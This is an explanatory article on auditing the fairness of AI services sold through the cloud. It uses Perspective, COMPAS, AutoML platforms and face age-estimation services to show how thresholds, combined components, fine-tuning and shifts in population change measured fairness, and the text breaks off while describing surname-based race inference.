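# Auditing the fairness of AI models sold as cloud services when their context is missing

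## AI services and how their fairness is measured

An AI service is a trained model, or a tool for making one, that a company (the provider) runs on its own computers and offers to others over the internet. Its customers are organisations that build the service into their own products or decisions, such as a newspaper that moderates reader comments or an employer that ranks applicants. Customers like this because they get a working model without collecting training data or hiring machine-learning staff. But different parties hold the facts needed to check whether the service treats people of different races, sexes or ages alike, so checking is harder than it would be if one organisation built and used the model itself.

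### One comment from start to finish

Perspective is a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Software sends it text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day, with the New York Times and Vox Media among its customers.

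Suppose a reader posts a comment under a news story. The newspaper's software sends the text to Perspective and receives a score of 0.9 about a tenth of a second later, the same score as in the sample call in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. The software hides any comment whose score is at or above a threshold. Coral, a comment platform for news organisations, lets each newsroom choose its threshold and sets it to 0.8 by default. This newspaper has kept the default, so the software hides the comment.

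Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, sees the text of a comment and its score. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) notes that a provider can also log the time, the sender's network address and the size of the input. Large commercial providers need a record like this anyway to bill for each call. The log doesn't show who wrote the comment, whom it answered or what the newspaper did with the score. Perspective scores only the text, so the same words get the same score whether they insult a stranger or are exchanged between friends.

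The newspaper sees the conversation, the account, the score and its own rule, but not the examples Jigsaw used to train the model. It also may not notice when the model changes, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a change log. The commenter sees only that the comment is missing, plus any explanation the newspaper gives, and may never learn that another company's model scored the comment.

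An auditor, someone outside the provider who tests the service, can send it their own sentences and read the scores. This is called black-box access because the auditor sees the inputs and outputs but not the model's internals, training data or code. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of access to test five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. With it, an auditor can show that a sentence scores higher when it names one group than when it names another. The auditor cannot tell whether the newspaper hid anything as a result, because the threshold is set in the newspaper's software, which the auditor cannot see.

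Jigsaw is closing Perspective on December 31, 2026, partly because AI has advanced and fewer customers want a standalone tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Like Perspective, the service in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide scores content and leaves customers to decide what to do with it. It returns thirteen scores for each text or image, for categories such as harassment and violence, and OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

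### Kinds of service and who can test them

Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Context*, sort AI services into three kinds by how much control the customer keeps.

Customers keep the most control with a platform that builds a model from their own data, a product that providers often call AutoML. The customer uploads a dataset, picks the column to predict, limits the training time and usually chooses a performance measure. The platform automates the rest, including the choice among candidate models. An outsider can get a reasonable idea of how the platform tends to behave by renting it and training a model on public data, as Lewicki and colleagues did with Microsoft's. But the outsider cannot examine a model that a bank has trained on its own loan records unless the bank grants access.

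Perspective belongs to the second kind, ready-made models behind an API, the interface through which software sends inputs and receives outputs. Other services of this kind translate text, transcribe speech or analyse faces. The provider has already trained the model, and the customer decides little beyond what to send and what to do with the output. Lins, Pandl and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, call this "inference as a service" and describe the typical product as a black box with little or no customisation. These services are still the easiest kind to test from outside, because providers often open them to anyone. Lewicki and colleagues could compare how well four companies' services estimate age by running the same photographs through all of them.

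A customer of a fully managed service, such as HireVue's for recruitment or Lunit's for radiology, buys a whole workflow and hands the provider nearly all control. The customer works through the provider's screens, and in a hiring service several models and processing steps may come between an applicant's video interview and the final ranking. Providers mostly give access to firms that deal with them directly, and they may restrict what visitors can try in a public demonstration, if there is one. An outside auditor of a hiring service may therefore be unable to query it, even though services of this kind most directly determine who gets an opportunity.

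Lewicki and colleagues left general-purpose language models out of their scheme, though they noted that some of their points might apply to these models. This omission matters more now than it did in 2023, because organisations use language models through APIs to classify, score and rank. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, give the examples of detecting hate speech and screening candidates. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, someone replying for the forum software Discourse wrote that its customers use a feature of its AI plugin that does everything the Perspective add-on did and also adapts to each community. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model providers and traced public documents outward to about 9,700 organisations. Their map is therefore densest around those providers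 and cannot measure market share, but it shows how many firms now stand between a model and its users.

A language model gives the customer more control than a ready-made model but less than one the customer builds. The customer typically leaves the model unchanged and defines the task by writing instructions in ordinary language. An auditor can easily query the same underlying model, but without those instructions the auditor is testing a different system from the one the customer uses, for example, to screen applicants. There can also be other companies between the customer and the model provider. A forum that moderates through Discourse, for instance, reaches the model through a software firm. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce a system.

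### Four measures and a dispute

Most fairness measures compare a rate between two groups. The best-known real example involves COMPAS, a commercial score from the company Northpointe that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. "Higher risk" below means any score that COMPAS labels medium or high, and reoffending means a new arrest.

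| | Did not reoffend, low risk | Did not reoffend, higher risk | Reoffended, low risk | Reoffended, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between two groups in the share that receives a given outcome:

gap = P(flagged, given group A) − P(flagged, given group B)

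COMPAS rated 58.8% of black defendants (2,174 of 3,696) and 34.8% of white defendants (854 of 2,454) as higher risk, a gap of 24 percentage points. This measure is easy to compute because it does not require data on who reoffended, but it is usually criticized for ignoring that information. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring or admissions, where a law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

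The **false positive rate** and **false negative rate** bring in the truth. With TP, FP, TN and FN for true and false positives and negatives,

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

and the fairness measure is the difference between the groups in each. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.8%) and 349 of 1,488 white ones (23.5%), a gap of 21 points. Among those who did, it missed 532 of 1,901 black defendants (28.0%) and 461 of 966 white ones (47.7%), a gap of 20 points in the other direction. In comment moderation a false positive is a legitimate comment that the site removes, and a false negative is abuse that stays up, so the two errors may harm different people.

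All of these figures depend on where the customer puts the threshold. The **AUC gap** does not. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and the gap is

ΔAUC = AUC(group A) − AUC(group B)

In a small example, a model scores the toxicity of four comments about each of two groups. For group A, the two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.7 and the two harmless ones 0.4 and 0.2. For group B, the toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6 and the harmless ones 0.7 and 0.2. The AUC is the share of toxic-harmless pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher. It is 1 for group A and 0.75 for group B, a gap of 0.25. Despite this gap, a site that removes comments scoring above 0.8 would get the same result for both groups, removing one of the two toxic comments and no harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.65, the site would make no errors for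 group A, but for group B it would remove one harmless comment and miss one toxic one.

The AUC gap is therefore attractive to an outside auditor who does not know the customer's threshold, and Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues build their auditing method around it for services that return continuous scores. But a large AUC gap can coexist with equal treatment at the threshold in use, as the eight comments show, and a small gap can coexist with unequal treatment. ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ordered 62.5% of pairs for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants, yet the same scores produced a 21-point gap in false positive rates.

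Northpointe rejected ProPublica's charge of bias by pointing to another measure, predictive parity: among people whom COMPAS flags, the share who go on to reoffend should be the same for each race. On ProPublica's own counts it nearly is, at 63% for black and 59% for white defendants. Neither side had its sums wrong. ProPublica started from the people who did not reoffend and counted how many COMPAS had flagged; Northpointe started from the flagged and counted how many reoffended. Chouldechova proved that the two standards must conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, as they did here (51% and 39%). If p is a group's reoffending rate and PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

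false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If both groups have a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%, the formula still yields false positive rates of about 46% and 28%. Better engineering cannot remove that difference unless prediction is perfect, so someone has to decide which error matters more in the particular setting.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the two-year dataset had inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the predictive values substantially but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. Auditors of moderation services face a similar problem because they choose the proportion of hateful texts in their test data. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues balanced their test data so that half the texts were hateful. Error rates from such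 a set may carry over to a real comment section if the texts are similar enough, but the share of flags that are correct will not if abuse is much rarer there.

### Why context matters

Lewicki and colleagues mainly argue that fairness depends on context, but that providers sell the same services for every context. A model that seems fair for one purpose can be misleading or harmful when a customer applies it to another. Javadi and colleagues had already noted that the same object-recognition service might help one customer run a warehouse and another run video surveillance. Similarly, an example in OpenAI's guide shows a still from a war film scoring 0.86 for violence. A film archive and a children's games site could both accept that score as accurate and still need to act on it differently.

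The choice of fairness measure raises the same difficulty. Lewicki and colleagues found that the bias tool in IBM's model-building platform supported only one measure, disparate impact, whatever the customer's application. They also cite an earlier review of hiring assessments, in which every provider that made concrete fairness claims relied on the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that compares groups' selection rates. Those providers had customers around the world, but neither EU nor UK law has an equivalent rule.

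Lewicki and colleagues accept that a model can carry its own biases, which then spread to every customer. If a service misreads one group's faces or dialect wherever it is used, an outsider can find that fault by querying it. Their argument is about using a measured gap in scores to conclude how people fared. An auditor needs three kinds of context to draw that conclusion.

The provider has the training data and knows what choices were made during development. Jigsaw, for instance, never documented who labelled Perspective's training comments, so researchers could measure disparities in its scores but not explain them. The customer knows the deployment setting, which includes the task, the threshold, any instructions to the model, the surrounding software and the people who review its output. Lewicki and colleagues see this knowledge as the customer's great advantage in judging whether a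 service is suitable, though many customers chose a ready-made service because they lack the expertise to judge it.

No single party has complete information about the people affected. The newspaper in the example can count the comments it hid, but it has probably never asked its readers their race or whether they have a disability, and Jigsaw received only the text.

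## How customers' settings and other software change a service's fairness

Two newspapers can send the same comments to the same service and get back the same scores, yet one may treat two groups of readers alike while the other removes far more comments from one group.

### One set of scores, several thresholds

Suppose an auditor sends a service twenty harmless comments, ten from each of two groups, and receives these toxicity scores:

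| | Scores of ten harmless comments |
|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Group B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |

Harmless comments from group B get an average toxicity score of 0.49, compared with 0.38 for those from group A, so the auditor can correctly report that the service rates group B's harmless comments as more toxic. The number of harmless comments removed depends on the site, and every removal is a false positive.

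| Threshold | Removed from group A | Removed from group B | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 points |
| 0.65 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 20 points |
| 0.55 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 30 points |
| 0.35 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 20 points |
| 0.15 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 points |

A site with a threshold of 0.75 removes one comment from each group. At 0.55 it removes two from group A and five from group B. The gap returns to zero at the much stricter threshold of 0.15, because the site removes nine in ten comments from both groups.

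An auditor who doesn't know the threshold could publish the whole table and let each customer find the row for its own threshold. That is a sensible way to report on a service with thousands of unknown customers, but it assumes that each customer only compares each score with a fixed threshold. A site might instead use the scores to sort its moderators' queue. The effective threshold is then the score of the last item the moderators review before their shift ends, so it changes with the day's traffic.

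Many customers also have several scores to act on. A forum that uses OpenAI's moderation service might remove a comment when any one of its category scores is high or only when several are. *From Models to Systems* (2024) discusses a similar problem in recommender systems, which combine several models' predictions about each item. Earlier fairness measures multiplied those predictions or took the largest, and the paper argues that this does not reflect how platforms serve recommendations. An auditor who guesses a moderation customer's rule wrongly will likewise measure the fairness of a different system from the one the customer runs.

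### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

Customers often combine a rented model with other software, such as a spam filter in front of it or a second vendor's model behind it. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that fair components do not always make a fair system, so it is not enough for each vendor to test only its own product.

Two filters that each satisfy demographic parity can violate it when combined. For example, an employer might interview only the applicants who pass both filters. Each filter passes half of group A and half of group B, so each has a demographic parity gap of zero. In group A, both filters pass the same applicants, so 50% of the group gets an interview. In group B, the filters' decisions are independent, so the second filter passes half of those who passed the first, and 25% of the group gets an interview.

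The missing fact is how far the two filters agree within each group. If they pass shares q₁ and q₂ of a group, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions in that group, then

share passing both = q₁q₂ + ρ × √(q₁(1 − q₁)) × √(q₂(1 − q₂))

If both shares are one half, this comes to 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 50% when ρ is 1 and 25% when ρ is 0. Testing either filter alone measures q₁ or q₂ but not ρ.

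Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, derived this relation for cases where a person needs only one acceptance. Agreement between the filters then lowers a group's chance of acceptance. If passing either filter were enough in the example above, 50% of group A and 75% of group B would get an interview. The same two products would therefore favour group B, whereas they favour group A when applicants must pass both.

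Their leading example has two lenders that each have plenty of data on one group and build their own models for it. Neither has enough data on a second group, so both buy the same model from a third party. Suppose all three models wrongly refuse 20% of the people who would repay. Each lender then has equal false negative rates for the two groups, a standard known as equal opportunity. In the first group, the lenders' mistakes are independent, so only 4% of the people who would repay are refused by both. In the second group, 20% are, because the shared model refuses the same people at both lenders. An auditor who examined either lender alone would find nothing wrong. The example is especially relevant to AI services because a popular service makes its customers' mistakes coincide.

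Gradwohl and colleagues also looked for the effect in about 890,000 loans made through Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, between 2007 and 2015. They simulated two competing firms and adjusted each firm's model to make it fairer. This often made the share of good borrowers with at least one offer less equal across groups. When the firms trained their models on 300 loans, it happened in nearly 80% of runs. With 100,000 loans, it happened in 30%, 16% and 17% of runs, depending on how the two models differed.

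The effect could be tiny, though. In one run reported in detail, the adjustment cut the firms' separate gaps from 0.60 and 3.43 percentage points to 0.40 and 0.99, while the joint gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44. The public data has no demographic information, so the two groups compared were people with and without a mortgage. The experiment is decent evidence that the problem can arise with ordinary models on real loans, but weak evidence of how much it harms any protected group.

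Dwork and Ilvento worked mainly with a stricter idea, individual fairness. It requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

The rule requires that two people's chances of a good outcome, p(u) and p(v), differ by no more than D(u, v), which is how much the people differ in what matters for the task. Suppose two colleges decide independently, and each admits one student with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. Suppose also that this gap of 0.49 exactly matches the difference in the students' qualifications. The students' chances of at least one offer are 0.75 and about 0.02. That gap of 0.73 is more than their qualifications justify, although each college obeyed the rule.

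Fair components can also produce an unfair result together when they have different purposes. In another of their examples, a university admits ten students with identical academic records. Two can already pay, and the other eight need some help. The aid office has too little money for everyone, so it offers each student a full package with the same probability. Admissions and the aid office each treat the students equally, but the two who can pay will attend either way, while the other eight can attend only if they are offered aid.

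Their advertising example is closer to how online services work. A page has room for one advertisement. An employer bids equally for qualified men and women, but a seller of household goods outbids it for new mothers. The employer notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for all women. It now reaches more women who are not new mothers, so the totals for men and women balance, but new mothers still never see the job. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data on parental status that would expose the problem.

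These theorems show that fair components can be unfair in combination, but not how often this happens in practice. Dwork and Ilvento expect it to be common in advertising and cite field studies of who sees job advertisements. They also found cases where fairness is preserved. If a set of components is fair and gives everyone at least an even chance of being accepted at least once, it stays fair when another fair component is added that also gives everyone at least an even chance of acceptance.

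Some gaps between groups that appear only when components are combined may not matter much. Suppose a filter gives everyone in group B a 75% chance of passing, while half of group A has a 100% chance and half has 50%. Both groups average 75%. After two independent tries, 93.75% of group B and 87.5% of group A have passed at least once. The group rates now differ, but any two people's chances are at least as close as before. Dwork and Ilvento treat this as a technicality of group measures. It is a good reason not to assume that every gap in a combined system means some component discriminates.

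A simpler problem is that slight unfairness can compound across components. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is a concern if it falls below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose an employer screens candidates with software from two vendors in sequence, and each passes 50% of the group A candidates it sees and 40% of group B's. Each vendor's ratio is 80%, which just meets the rule, but after both screens 25% of group A and 16% of group B remain, a ratio of 64%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of this compounding when several systems each slightly disadvantage the same people, and calls the way fairness guarantees combine "little-understood".

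### People as part of the system

Human reviewers are also components of the system, and they can remove a gap between groups as well as create one. Suppose a service flags 20% of group A's harmless comments and 40% of group B's, and moderators check every flag before the site removes a comment. If they uphold half of the flags on group A and a quarter of those on group B, the site removes 10% of each group's harmless comments. The service still has a fault, which gives the moderators a lot of extra work, but an auditor would be wrong to report that the site removes a larger share of group B's harmless comments.

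A system can be unfair even if its model and its human reviewers are both fair. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example of this in a system that decides some cases automatically and passes the rest to a person. This can happen because a model that is fair over all cases may not be fair over the subset it decides.

For example, a site receives 100 harmless comments from each group, half of them short and half long. On its own, the service would wrongly flag ten from each group, but group A's ten are all long and group B's are all short. The moderators wrongly flag one comment in ten, whatever its length and whoever wrote it. If the site lets the service decide the short comments and sends the long ones to the moderators, the moderators make five mistakes for each group. The service makes none for group A and ten for group B.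 The overall error rate is therefore 5% for group A and 15% for group B, although the service and the moderators would each be fair if they judged every comment. The routing rule causes the gap, and an outsider would probably never hear about it.

### When the customer retrains the model

Some customers fine-tune a provider's model, which means training it further on their own data. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) used a theorem and a large experiment to examine the effect on fairness, and found that the customer's version does not necessarily inherit the fairness the provider built in.

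Their theorem treats a model as a weighted sum of features that the provider has learned. The customer keeps the features and learns new weights, r. Let ε₀ be the provider's limit on how strongly its model's average output varies with a protected attribute, and ε₁ the corresponding figure for the customer's model. Let η be the limit that the customer sets for a second attribute it cares about. Then

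(ε₁ / ε₀) × C ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η × C′

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the customer's weights, and C and C′ depend on the models and features. On the left, a customer whose model depends on the first attribute more than the provider's did needs larger weights. On the right, a customer that wants a small η has to keep its weights small. So fine-tuning can undo the provider's fairness, but this may get in the way of the customer's own fairness aim or cost it accuracy. Since C and C′ vary with the models, the inequality gives the direction of the pressure and cannot predict its size.

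Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds. The background stood in for a protected attribute, because water birds mostly appear over water and a model may learn to judge the bird by its surroundings. They sampled the photographs so that 40% showed water birds on water and each of the other three combinations of bird and background made up 20%.

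In one experiment, researchers trained the provider's models from 20 random starting points, with a penalty for unfairness that ranged from 0 (none) to 25.6. The penalty used one of three measures: demographic parity, equal false positive rates, or equal rates of both false and true positives. They then fine-tuned the last layer of each model, again with penalties from 0 to 25.6, to imitate customers with different priorities.

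The customer's trade-off between accuracy and fairness got worse as the provider's penalty got stronger. The provider's choice of measure affected that trade-off more than the customer's choice did, and using the same measure as the provider gave the customer no consistent advantage. Hopkins and colleagues show the size of the losses only in charts.

Results from bird photographs may not hold for loan applications, and a customer who retrains more than the last layer has more room to correct unfairness. The paper also cautions against concluding that providers should ignore fairness, since ignoring it is a design choice that affects customers too. A good result for the provider's model does not show that a fine-tuned version is fair, so the auditor has to test the version that the customer runs.

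### Choices the provider makes for the customer

Customers who build their own model on an AutoML platform still let the platform rank the candidate models, usually by accuracy or a similar measure. Lewicki and colleagues tested how this ranking affects fairness on Microsoft's Azure platform, using three public datasets: Adult, which has census records for predicting income; German Credit, which classifies loan applicants as good or bad risks; and the COMPAS data on reoffending. For each dataset, they compared the model Azure ranked highest with the fairest model it had produced.

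They measured fairness by demographic parity difference across age, race and sex. The top-ranked model was often more biased than an available alternative, by up to 12% for the German Credit data split by sex. This most likely means 12 percentage points, because the measure is a difference between two percentages. They describe the fairer models' accuracy as "only marginally lower" and plot the values without stating a figure, so it is unclear exactly how much accuracy the fairer models lose.

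Chance may account for part of the 12%, because it is the largest of several comparisons and German Credit has only 1,000 records. Picking the fairest of many models after seeing the results also tends to overstate how fair that model is. And demographic parity ignores who repaid, so a lender might have a legitimate reason to prefer the top-ranked model. Even so, "best" meant best at prediction, and a customer who accepted the default never weighed the alternatives.

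Azure customers could choose another model from the list, but Google's AutoML product provided only the final model when Lewicki and colleagues examined it for their 2023 paper. Most platforms also did not support the open-source tools researchers had built to reduce bias, so customers had to rely on what the provider offered.

With ready-made models, the provider even decides what the score is supposed to mean. Baidu and Face++, two Chinese providers, both sold beauty scores for photographs of faces. Baidu returned one score, while Face++ returned two, for a male and a female perspective. A matchmaking site that rented such a service would adopt the provider's idea of beauty, and could not change it by choosing a different threshold. Lewicki and colleagues think that nobody should sell such a service.

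### What an auditor would need from the customer

The threshold is the easiest thing for a customer to disclose and probably the most useful. The auditor needs the value for each score in use, the rule that combines them, and the dates of any changes. The dates matter because a site that lowers its threshold from 0.75 to 0.55 during a busy election week changes its error rates even though the model stays the same.

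An auditor of a language model needs the customer's instructions word for word, along with any documents or earlier messages that the software adds, because this text can change how the model treats a group. The customer's settings can also affect fairness. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that firms serving the public often adapt a model with prompt guidelines or a safe mode. They also find that many AI products come with little documentation of their dependencies, so a customer may be unable to list all the components it uses.

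Where a list of components exists, it should give their order and the rule that sends a case from one to the next. Pass rates for each component are not enough, because both vendors in the two-filter example could truthfully report passing 50% of each group. The problem would show up in records that link both filters' decisions on each applicant to the final result and, where the customer has it, to the applicant's group.

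The same records should show what people did with the output, such as which flags moderators upheld, which recommendations a recruiter ignored, and who won an appeal. With these final outcomes, an auditor can measure a gap without understanding every component. Finding out where the gap comes from and who should fix it requires details of the components.

Explanations are a poor substitute for these records. *AI Supply Chains* also examined what happens when each firm in a chain explains only its own model and the last firm combines the explanations. In the worst case, the error in the combined explanation grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations, people who followed a combined explanation to reverse a decision had to change more about themselves than if they had followed a direct explanation of the whole system.

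An auditor with full records from one customer would still miss the problem in the lending example, where each lender is fair but the shared model leads both to reject the same people. The auditor would have to follow the same applicants across several lenders to find it, and competitors have little reason to pool their records.

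## Unknown populations and unrecorded group membership

With a customer's full records, an auditor could see what the service did with each input, but perhaps not whom it affected. This matters because the same service can treat two groups alike in one population and differently in another. Most customers also never record who belongs to which group, so an auditor may have to estimate any gap between groups without that information.

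### Age estimates from four services

Lewicki and colleagues ran photographs from UTKFace, a public collection of labelled faces, through the age-estimation services of Amazon, Baidu, Face++ and Microsoft. They scored each service by its mean absolute error, the average number of years between its estimates and the labelled ages. They first compared Asian, black, Indian and white faces, and then split each group at age 60. The table gives the lowest and highest error among the four groups, in years.

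| | All ages | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 to 9.2 | 4.7 to 6.3 | 15.7 to 20.0 |
| Baidu | 5.3 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 5.5 | 10.8 to 15.7 |
| Face++ | 6.7 to 8.7 | 6.1 to 9.1 | 7.0 to 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 5.2 to 5.9 | 3.4 to 4.3 | 9.2 to 11.2 |

Lewicki and colleagues saw "no obvious differences" by race alone. This slightly understates the gap for Baidu, whose error was about 2.5 years larger for black faces than for Asian ones, but age clearly mattered much more. Amazon's age estimates for Asian people over 60 were off by almost 20 years on average. Face++ was the exception, with errors that changed little with age and, for white faces, were smaller among people over 60.

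A group's overall error is a weighted average of its errors at different ages. If s is the share of the group aged 60 or over, then

overall error = (1 − s) × error under 60 + s × error at 60 and over

Amazon's errors for Asian faces were 4.87 years under 60 and 19.98 years from 60 up. For white faces they were 5.34 and 16.75. Putting these into the formula gives

Asian faces: 4.87 + 15.11s

White faces: 5.34 + 11.41s

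If both groups have the same share of people over 60, their errors are equal when that share is about 13% (0.47 / 3.70). Amazon's service is more accurate for Asian faces below that share and for white faces above it. The groups may also differ in age, as in the last two rows.

| Aged 60 or over | Error for Asian faces | Error for white faces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of both groups | 6.4 years | 6.5 years |
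| 60% of both groups | 13.9 years | 12.2 years |
| 40% of Asian and 10% of white people | 10.9 years | 6.5 years |
| 10% of Asian and 40% of white people | 6.4 years | 9.9 years |

A university might resemble the first row, and a chain of care homes might resemble the second. In the third row, Asian people get much worse estimates, but most of the difference would disappear if the auditor compared people of the same age. Both facts are worth reporting, since people did receive the worse estimates and age helps to explain why.

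In the UTKFace test, people over 60 probably made up 22% to 24% of every racial group. The paper's overall errors for Amazon and Microsoft fit its age breakdown only if the overall table swaps the labels for Indian and white faces. Amazon's overall error for white faces was therefore probably 7.85 years, not the printed 7.20, which would make the gap with Asian faces (8.39 years) about half as large as the table shows.

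Two age bands are still too crude for some uses, such as a website that checks whether its visitors are adults and needs accurate estimates near 18, not near 60. For faces aged 15 to 24, Microsoft's error was 2.61 years for Asian faces and 5.21 years for Indian faces, although its overall errors for the four racial groups were within 0.7 years of each other. Lewicki and colleagues add that they could equally well have looked at people with glasses, headwear or facial tattoos. A provider can't test every possible split, and it doesn't know which ones matter to each customer.

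### Whether fairness survives a change of population

The weighted average assumes that the service's error for a subgroup, say white people over 60, stays the same wherever they live. If so, an auditor could publish the error for each subgroup and let customers calculate the overall error for their own populations. Medical research suggests that this assumption is often too optimistic.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs and patient information. Their 12,024 training cases came from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. They counted the model as correct when the right condition was among its top three predictions. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other US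 cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

The Colombian patients were somewhat older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US, but a different age mix cannot by itself create a gap between age groups. The mix of conditions also differed within age groups. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, while actinic keratosis was more common in the Colombian data. Older women with one common diagnosis also had more pictures per case in Colombia, with a median of five compared with three in the US. The model's accuracy within age groups had changed, so reweighting the US results by age would not have predicted the gap.

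Their second case stayed within one hospital. They trained a model on patients in the general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on patients in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from being one of the worse-served groups to one of the better-served.

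Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4. A provider that corrects a service for its own test population could likewise make it less fair for some customers. These were research models, and we can't tell from two cases how common such reversals are. But they are a good reason to distrust a fairness result measured on a population unlike the customer's.

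Some fairness measures still apply when the population changes, depending on what changes. Suppose a larger share of comments is toxic on a site than in the test set, but toxic and harmless comments from each group otherwise look the same. The service's false positive and false negative rates for each group will carry over to the site. Its demographic parity gap may not, because it also depends on the share of each group's comments that are toxic.

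For this kind of change, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, proved a limit on how large the demographic parity gap can become. With two groups,

new gap ≤ old gap + B(A) × |TPR(A) − FPR(A)| + B(B) × |TPR(B) − FPR(B)|

TPR is the share of toxic comments that the service flags, and FPR is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. B(A) is the most that the toxic share of group A's comments could differ from its value in the test set, and B(B) is the same limit for group B.

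For example, a service flags 80% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones from either group. In the test set, 10% of each group's comments are toxic, so the service flags 17% of comments from each group and the gap in flag rates is zero. If each group's toxic share on a customer's site could differ from the test set's by up to 10 points, the gap could reach 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 14 points, with 20% of group A's comments and none of group B's being toxic. If the toxic share rose to 20% in both groups, the gap would stay at zero, so the limit can be far too pessimistic when both groups change in the same direction.

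The formula also allows a larger change for a more accurate service. A service that flagged comments at random would have no demographic parity gap in any population, because its decisions would not depend on what people wrote.

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on about 1.6 million US census survey records. They trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and compared the results for men and women. When they applied models from 2014 to the same states in 2018, their limit on how much the gap between men and women could change overestimated the actual change but had the right order of magnitude. For models moved between states, they used a related limit that allows people's characteristics to change but assumes that the link between those characteristics and income stays the same. This limit was useful for only some choices of threshold.

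Neither limit applies when both kinds of change happen at once, as they did between the US and Colombian skin cases. An auditor also has to choose the values of B, which requires some idea of how the customer's population differs from the test set. If the customer can supply only a rough range, the auditor can at least use the formula to check whether that uncertainty is large enough to matter.

A newer method avoids specifying how the population will change. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the largest fairness gap in any population within a chosen distance of the test data. The distance measures how much people's features would have to change, on average, to turn the test sample into the new population. They developed the method partly because measured gaps can vary widely even when the population stays the same, as they found when they repeatedly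 drew 1,000 records from one dataset and measured the gap for a fixed model.

The method holds constant each group's share of the population and the share of each true label within the group, so it cannot cover a site where one group posts more toxic comments than in the test set, or a hospital where a disease is more common. The auditor must also choose the distance and know which group each test subject belongs to.

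### When nobody has recorded the groups

An outside auditor can test a model with labelled photographs or with sentences written to name a group, but finding out how a customer's actual applicants or readers fared requires knowing which groups they belong to. Missing demographic data also weakens the bias audits of hiring software that New York City requires.

The law sometimes restricts the collection of data on group membership. US companies that offer credit cards and car loans have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain that these companies could not require applicants to state their race and could only invite them to do so, for compliance checks. Health plans could ask new members, but not existing ones, about race and ethnicity.

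Regulators and companies therefore often infer race from names and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, takes census data on how common a surname is in each group and where each group lives. It assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, and calculates

P(group, given surname and area) ∝ P(group, given surname) × P(area, given group)

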